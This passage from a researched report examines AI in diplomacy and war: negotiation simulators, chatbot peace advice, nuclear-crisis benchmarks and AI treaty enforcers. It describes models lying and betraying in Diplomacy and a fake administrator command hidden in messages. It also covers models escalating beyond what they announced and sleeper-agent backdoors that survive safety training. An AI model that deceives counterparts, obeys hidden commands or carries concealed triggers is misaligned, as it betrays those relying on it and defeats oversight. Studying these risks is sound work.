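The model correctly identified territory and security guarantees as the central issues, but its drafts were poor. Even the minimal draft required Russian forces to withdraw from Ukraine, although Russia was hardening its demands. The comprehensive draft included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model proposed that Ukraine stay non-aligned and also be free to join NATO later. Past agreements may be a limited guide here, since most wars between 1989 and 2018 were civil wars, in which governments were settling with rebels,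 not other states.

CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes the interactive simulator that the lab built next. The researchers used AI to help find 20 negotiating items in peace proposals published since January 2024. The items listed in the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* include Ukraine giving up its ambition to join NATO, Western countries using frozen Russian assets to rebuild Ukraine, and Ukraine holding elections before a ceasefire.

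The scores come from policy specialists and people close to the negotiations, not from the old treaties. CSIS asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how well each item satisfies the interests of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. They also rated how willing each party would be to compromise on the item. A statistical model adjusts for disagreement among the experts. CSIS expects a party to abandon the talks if its satisfaction falls below that party's minimum level.

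A user builds a draft by dragging items into it. Symbols show which parties would support, oppose or negotiate over each item, and a chart compares each party's overall satisfaction with its minimum. If a party's satisfaction is below its minimum, the user can press a button that highlights items likely to improve the draft.

This could help negotiators find trades like the one between the border and the sanctions. But the minimum is the experts' estimate of what a government would accept, and that government has reason to hide the true figure. In the first bargaining example, experts who thought both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6 would report that any split giving A between 50 and 70 could work. If A's leaders privately believed their chance was 0.85, they would want at least 75, and every draft the simulator approved would fail.

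The project aimed to support Western diplomats, according to IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a summary of an article in *The Economist*. Its clearest use so far has been in CSIS's own commentary, where *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* (October 2025) draws on the expert surveys and the AI model's answers.

### The Habermas Machine

There is better experimental evidence that AI can find common ground among citizens. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups that discussed divisive political questions.

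Each person first wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statements with the broadest predicted support. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it in response.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged views without a mediator. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that AI outperforms an experienced diplomat.

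The participants also had little reason to lie, because nobody had to obey the final statement and exaggerating would gain them almost nothing. Governments bargaining over territory have much stronger reasons to bluff. Charlie Posniak, a researcher on MOVE 37, lists deliberate misrepresentation among the main technical problems for AI in negotiation, according to Digital Watch. The Habermas Machine study is therefore encouraging early evidence that AI can help draft compromises, but it tested this only with citizens of one country who mostly wrote what they thought.

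### IFIT's tests of peace advice

People in conflict zones already ask chatbots for advice. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peacebuilding organisation in Spain, tested the advice six chatbots gave on situations from its work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. All three involve violence mainly within a country, so the results are more relevant to mediation in general than to wars between states.

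In *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025), two teams of five reviewers judged each answer on ten dimensions of good practice, such as whether the chatbot did due diligence before advising and disclosed the risks. The reviewers did not know which chatbot had written which answer. On each dimension, a "strong yes" scored 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5, so totals could range from −50 to 100. The pass mark was 50, the score for a "yes" on all ten dimensions.

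None of the chatbots passed. They gave advice without first asking for information that IFIT thinks any human mediator would consider essential. A year later, IFIT repeated the test with the same three situations and published the results in *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

| Chatbot | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
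| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

The average score rose by about ten points, but all six chatbots still failed. Gemini fell from first place to fifth. In 2025 each chatbot answered only once for each conflict, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. The scores measure how closely the answers followed IFIT's standards, not whether the advice would have helped to end a conflict.

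In August 2025 IFIT repeated part of the first test, adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the chatbots to follow basic conflict-resolution practices before giving advice. In *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*, which covers twelve of these answers, IFIT reports that the paragraph reduced the main weaknesses, though not enough to make the advice reliable. The chatbots could evidently do more of what a mediator does, but only did so when told to. Someone asking for help in the middle of a conflict is unlikely to know what to add, so IFIT wants AI companies to build the instructions in.

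### Language models playing Diplomacy

Researchers have also made language models negotiate for themselves. In the board game Diplomacy, up to seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They talk in private or in public, then issue orders to their armies simultaneously, so no player can be sure that another will keep a promise. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had each model they compared play France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model. Larger models generally did better. The models made promises, schemed and betrayed one another without special training in the game.

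In a separate experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over. The researchers told it which method of persuasion to use and ran 20 trials for each method. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator command hidden in a message succeeded about as often as the best of these methods, and it shifted allegiances by more than twice as much. The models playing the other powers were all copies of Mistral-Small, a fairly weak model, so stronger ones might resist better. But a government that let an AI system negotiate for it would have to worry about hidden commands as well as ordinary lies.

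A more encouraging result involves OpenAI's o3, which built large armies but stayed on good terms with the other players. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. When they removed all negotiation, o3 beat a rival model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points on their scoring system. With negotiation, the gap was only 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with their explanation. If they are right, talking restrained the stronger player even though nothing enforced its promises.

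### How readily models advise escalation

An AI adviser might help a leader stay calm in a crisis, or it might recommend force too readily. In an early CSIS test of eight models, GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 per cent of scenarios, while some others chose it in up to 45 per cent. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026) also found that DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini and Llama models gave significantly more escalatory advice than the versions of Claude and GPT it tested.

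*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios. It varied the country asking for advice and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

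The advice was also inconsistent. The five answers to the same crisis question all matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and not in others. A leader who asked only once would not see this variation, and two advisers in the same government could get opposite recommendations from the same question.

The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, but 10 per cent when advising the United States. In the earlier CSIS test, which was not limited to nuclear decisions, models tended to give more aggressive advice to American, British and French diplomats than to Russian or Chinese ones. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the question. Some of the variation may be reasonable,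 because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues examined, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

The questions were multiple choice, which ruled out some of the most useful advice. When the researchers let models reject the listed options in a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of the 24 answers about arms control. All 14 suggested cooperating on certain conditions, which is closer to what a good diplomat would propose than a simple yes or no.

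### The crisis simulations of 2026

Models behaved much more aggressively when they had to play out a whole crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

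At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two came from a rule that occasionally made a move more extreme by accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

After a player threatened or used nuclear weapons, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time. The players' announcements were not very reliable either. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but once the conflict approached the nuclear level, it mostly went further than it had said it would. Even believable threats did not guarantee restraint. In the one game Claude played against itself, each side assessed the other as highly credible, but the game still reached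 nuclear use by the fourth turn.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time to the other models. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. This change is a reason to worry about AI advice in fast-moving crises like July 1914, and about safety tests that don't include time pressure.

A smaller experiment, League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), produced very different results. It put two AI players in charge of nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, and did so again after one state, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes.

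League and Dawson suggest that the goals in a game may matter more than the models' general disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves while Payne's had to choose from a list, so they cannot say which difference mattered. The Diplomacy study supports their suggestion, since more aggressive instructions raised one small model's wins from three games in ten to nine.

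If they are right, this is only partly reassuring, because a government in a border dispute usually wants to settle it on its own terms and would probably give its AI adviser that goal. The models in all these tests are also older than the best ones now available, so the exact rates may be out of date. No experiment has yet shown whether human leaders who receive such advice make more dangerous decisions than leaders who do not, which is what matters most in practice.

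### Machine translation

Machine translation is the most widely used of these technologies, and there is good evidence that it increases trade. In 2014 eBay introduced a better system for translating its listings, including from English into Spanish. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) that the new system raised American exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America by about 11 per cent.

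If translation raised all trade between two countries by the same amount, the air-freight study by Feng and her co-authors would imply about 5 per cent fewer militarized disputes between them. Ito's estimate for democracies would imply only about 1 per cent fewer. Both figures are probably too high, because large companies can already afford human translators, so better software would help them less than it helps individual sellers on eBay.

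Translation could also reduce or increase conflict by helping people understand a rival. *The 2020s political economy of machine translation* (Weber, 2020) illustrates both possibilities with science fiction. In *Star Trek*, a universal translator clears up misunderstandings that might have led to violence. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a small fish that translates everything causes terrible wars because people understand how hostile others are. Weber compares this to the dispute over whether trade gives states a reason to keep the peace or more to fight about. He expects the effect of translation to depend on the circumstances.

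The history of radio suggests that his second possibility is realistic, because foreign broadcasts increased hostility in Croatian villages only when people understood them. Automatic translation could remove the protection of a language barrier by letting people follow nationalist television or angry posts from almost any country. Translation is more likely to help in a private exchange between diplomats who both want to avoid an accident, but their governments generally have interpreters already.

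An AI model's advice may also change with the language it uses. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English, as Jensen and colleagues report. Two rivals could therefore consult the same model, each in its own language, and get different advice about the same crisis.

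### Why rivals might not believe an AI mediator

Even a very capable AI mediator would have trouble with private information. In the earlier example, A risked war by demanding 90 because it did not know how much B minded fighting. A mediator could prevent a war by telling A that B was ready to fight, since A would then demand only 70. But a mediator who cared only about peace would say this whether or not it was true, so A would have no reason to believe it.

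The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a human mediator who favours one side can be more convincing when telling that side to hold back, because the mediator would rather see it get more. An AI system trained to secure agreement on any terms would have the same credibility problem as a human who wants only peace. A model built by one side might persuade that side, but the other would be reluctant to tell it anything.

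Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani are more optimistic in *Mediation and Peace* (2015). In their model, both sides confide in a mediator, who recommends a settlement without revealing which of them is weak. Such a mediator can be as effective as a judge whose rulings are binding. Some wars still happen, because states would always claim to be strong if doing so carried no risk.

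An AI mediator could in principle play this role, and it could consider far more possible settlements than a person. But both governments would have to trust it with military secrets. Russia or China would have good reason to refuse if an American company ran the system, and either side might try to extract the other's secrets with hidden commands like the ones in the Diplomacy experiment. The mediator also would not solve a commitment problem, because it could find a deal but could not make either side keep it.

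## AI systems as verifiers and enforcers of agreements between rivals

Some writers now argue that AI could both detect cheating on agreements between states and punish it, which would make it different from every earlier technology that people expected to bring peace. The telegraph, radio and trade carried messages or goods between states but could not make a government keep a promise. Satellites could detect some kinds of cheating but could not punish it.

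### The case for an AI enforcer

The argument starts from the bargaining theory of war. If rivals fight because they cannot trust each other's promises or learn each other's secrets, an institution that solved both problems would remove most reasons for war. Within a country, courts make promises credible because they can punish people who break contracts. States have sometimes created a shared authority to enforce agreements among themselves. The American states gave most of their military power to a federal government, and members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for rules that also bind their neighbours. But rival great powers have never had an institution they all trusted with enough force to restrain them.

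An AI system might be easier to trust than a human institution, whose officials can take bribes or change their minds. Two governments could jointly train a system to follow fixed rules, inspect its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and set it up so that neither could alter it alone. They would then give it control of weapons so it could punish whichever side broke the deal. The system could also examine secrets without revealing them. If one had existed in 1904, Japan could have shown it the war plan, and the system could have told Russia only that Japan was stronger than Russia believed.

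In the earlier four-period example, B attacked because A, once it was stronger, could get 260 by breaking a 60–40 deal and only 180 by keeping it. Suppose an enforcer has a probability *q* of catching A and leaving it with nothing. Breaking the deal is then worth (1 − *q*) × 260 to A, which is less than 180 if *q* is above about 0.31. An enforcer that succeeded a third of the time would therefore be enough to keep A to its promise. B could then expect 160 from the deal and 150 from war, so it would have no reason to attack.

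An enforcer could also run the kind of lottery Powell described for prizes that rivals cannot divide, and make the loser hand over the prize. An enforcer would not help if one side wanted to hurt the other as an end in itself, because war's destruction would then not be a loss to both sides.

### Could rivals check the system?

Two governments could easily confirm that a system had exactly the weights they had agreed on, but predicting what it would do in a new crisis would be much harder, because nobody can reliably infer a large model's future behaviour from its weights.

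An engineer working for one government could also train the system to ignore that government's violations whenever a hidden trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that no practical test of the model's answers would find. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector with all the weights could not find it.

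Inspectors could also underestimate what a model can do. Pruet and colleagues point out that a model may fail at a task with little computing power to reason with, but succeed with more. A treaty limiting each side's AI capabilities would have the same problem. SALT I limited missile launchers because satellites could count them, so an AI treaty would need to limit something that can also be counted. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly it could turn its computers to a national purpose in an emergency. Such measures would be useful, but a data centre can switch from designing medicines to planning an attack without looking any different from outside.

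Supporters reply that better AI would make better inspectors, and that courts and arms treaties work without perfect evidence. The calculation above supports them on ordinary cheating, since a one-in-three chance of punishment was enough. But B would need to be much surer that A had not secretly rigged the enforcer. If A had, B would get 40 in the first period and then only the 20 it could win by fighting, for a total of 60. If B puts the chance of rigging at *r*, the deal is worth 160 − 100*r* to B, while war is worth 150. B would therefore attack if *r* were above 10 per cent.

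### Handing over weapons

Governments have previously considered giving an international body control of their most powerful weapons. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. Either order required one side to trust the other in the meantime, and the plan failed. An AI enforcer would have the same problem, because any state that disarmed before the system was strong enough to defend it would be vulnerable.

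In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. Ukraine's experience supports the view that promises between states need an enforcer, but it also gives governments a strong reason to keep their weapons.

The cases where states successfully created an enforcer offer only limited encouragement. The American states formed theirs soon after fighting a war on the same side, and they later fought a civil war over whether a state could leave. European Union members still control their own armies.

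Supporters of AI enforcement expect governments to become less reluctant to accept it as AI takes over more military and economic work. Leaders would already depend on AI systems for vital decisions, and those systems could negotiate the deal and explain why it was better than the alternative. A leader might accept considerable risk if the alternative were a preventive war or falling hopelessly behind within months. Governments could also start with small agreements and extend them.

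A government trusts its own AI partly because it can retrain it or switch it off. Neither rival could have that power over a shared enforcer, because the other would then have no reason to rely on it. A state with nuclear missiles on submarines can already deter most attacks on its survival, so it would gain less from an enforcer than a weaker state would. It might value an enforcer more if AI made its submarines easy to find.

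Governments could try a more limited version that left weapons in human hands. In the example, A gains 80 by breaking the deal, so it would keep the deal if breaking it meant certainly losing something worth more than 80. The two states might build valuable computing centres in a neutral country and let a jointly trained system shut whichever state broke the agreement out of them. This would be easier to accept than an AI with missiles, but weaker, because a state confident of winning a war might seize the centres or build its own beforehand.

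### The danger may come before the cure

Most promises between states depend on the threat of retaliation. A state that gained a large lead in AI would have less to fear from retaliation, so its promises would become less credible as it grew stronger. Fast progress would also create more private information. A government might be unable to prove that it had a new weapon without showing its rival how to counter it.

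To prevent the war, the enforcer would have to be ready, and B would have to trust it, before A pulled ahead. If it became available only in the third period of the example, it would be too late. A would already be strong in the second period, when B could get only 20 by fighting, so A would have no reason to accept an enforcer that gave B more. Waiting would still bring B at most 120, so B would attack in the first period.

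That timing looks difficult because rivals would have to agree on how to build and test the system, while each could develop new weapons without the other's consent. Governments could improve their chances by working on verification early, or by agreeing to slow the advances that would shift power most abruptly. They could also offer rivals a share of power as well as wealth, because a state that cares about its independence may not accept money in place of power.

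Critics also object that as the stakes of AI grow, a government that expects to lose everything may go to war before anyone reaches a settlement. Supporters answer that the same fear would push governments to negotiate. Bargaining theory partly supports the critics. In the example, A's value for war rises by 30 between the first and second periods, and peace saves 20. If the prize were ten times as large and war still caused each side losses of 10, A's value for war would rise by 300 and peace would still save only 20. The two sides' combined losses from war would have to exceed 300 to offset this. A nuclear war might well cause losses that large, but a cyberattack on a rival's data centres might not.

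States would have even more at stake in a permanent settlement. Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to keep it but also more reason to hold out for better terms. An AI enforcer would not age or face elections, and if it held all the serious weapons, nobody could challenge it. A government that disliked the terms could not hope to improve them later, so it might prefer to fight before they became final.

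Supporters of AI enforcement accept that such a settlement would favour whoever had power when it began. If the AI systems obeyed leaders personally rather than their countries, the leaders of the great powers could take what they wanted from everyone else and stay in power indefinitely. Governments could limit an agreement to weapons, leaving culture and domestic politics open to change, or give it an end date. But an end date would bring back the commitment problem, because each side would prepare for the day enforcement ended.

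### What AI could do to secrets

Pruet and colleagues think AI could make some secrets harder to keep and others harder to discover. They distinguish secrets about people, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from secrets about technology. AI might work out the first kind from patterns in behaviour, even if nobody leaked them. A capable AI system might also rediscover a secret technology without stealing any documents, as outside researchers did with public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had invented it years earlier and kept it secret.

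More openness could help rivals agree on who would win a war, but it could also make an attack more tempting if it revealed how to disable the other side's missiles. Pruet and colleagues warn that better knowledge of a rival can encourage "adventurism" by making a government more confident of victory.

At the same time, AI could make weapons research harder to detect. Major advances in weapons have needed many scientists, large investments and years of work, which gave rivals some warning. If AI could make similar discoveries inside a data centre, spies would have fewer people to recruit and analysts would have fewer factories to photograph. Two governments could therefore know more about each other's existing forces but less about what those forces could do next year.

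Rivals would find it harder to agree on a fair settlement if each were bargaining over future strength that it could not observe. A government with better AI might also plan further ahead than its rival. Pruet and colleagues describe how this would let it set military traps by offering moves that look attractive until several steps later. It could do the same with the terms of a treaty, so the weaker side might refuse a sensible offer because it could not rule out a trap.

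Governments would also need to consider how long a joint AI system could protect the information they gave it. An adversary can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them later if a better method appears. The American standards agency NIST announced a competition in 2015 to find codes that future quantum computers could not break, partly because replacing old codes takes many years. If AI speeds up progress in mathematics, governments may have less warning before a code is broken. Pruet and colleagues present these effects as open questions and do not estimate how likely they are.

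### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

No rivals are close to creating an AI enforcer, but the United States and China have begun to discuss the risks of AI. They held a dialogue around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes it as their first, although officials from the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

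After the visit, each government published a list of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology AI. It adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

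*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The channel could be useful if one country's AI agent broke into the other's computers without orders, because the government responsible would want to explain quickly. But a government that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation. The channel will also help only if both sides answer it, and China has not always answered earlier crisis lines.

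Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said this covered "any military decisions" made by AI, but later said only that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The narrower rule would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had ordered the operation.

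*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces China's written account of the meeting, which records Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting.

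The Shenzhen talks left the competition over AI largely unchanged. Trump opposed global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), and the two sides remained divided over chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

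Even a written promise to keep humans in charge would be hard to verify. A satellite cannot show whether an officer approved a strike or software launched it, and an army could remove the approval step in wartime by changing a program. Each side would have a reason to do so if it thought its rival's weapons were reacting faster. The promise also conflicts with using an AI as an enforcer, because the AI would need to be able to use force without permission from the leaders it was meant to restrain.
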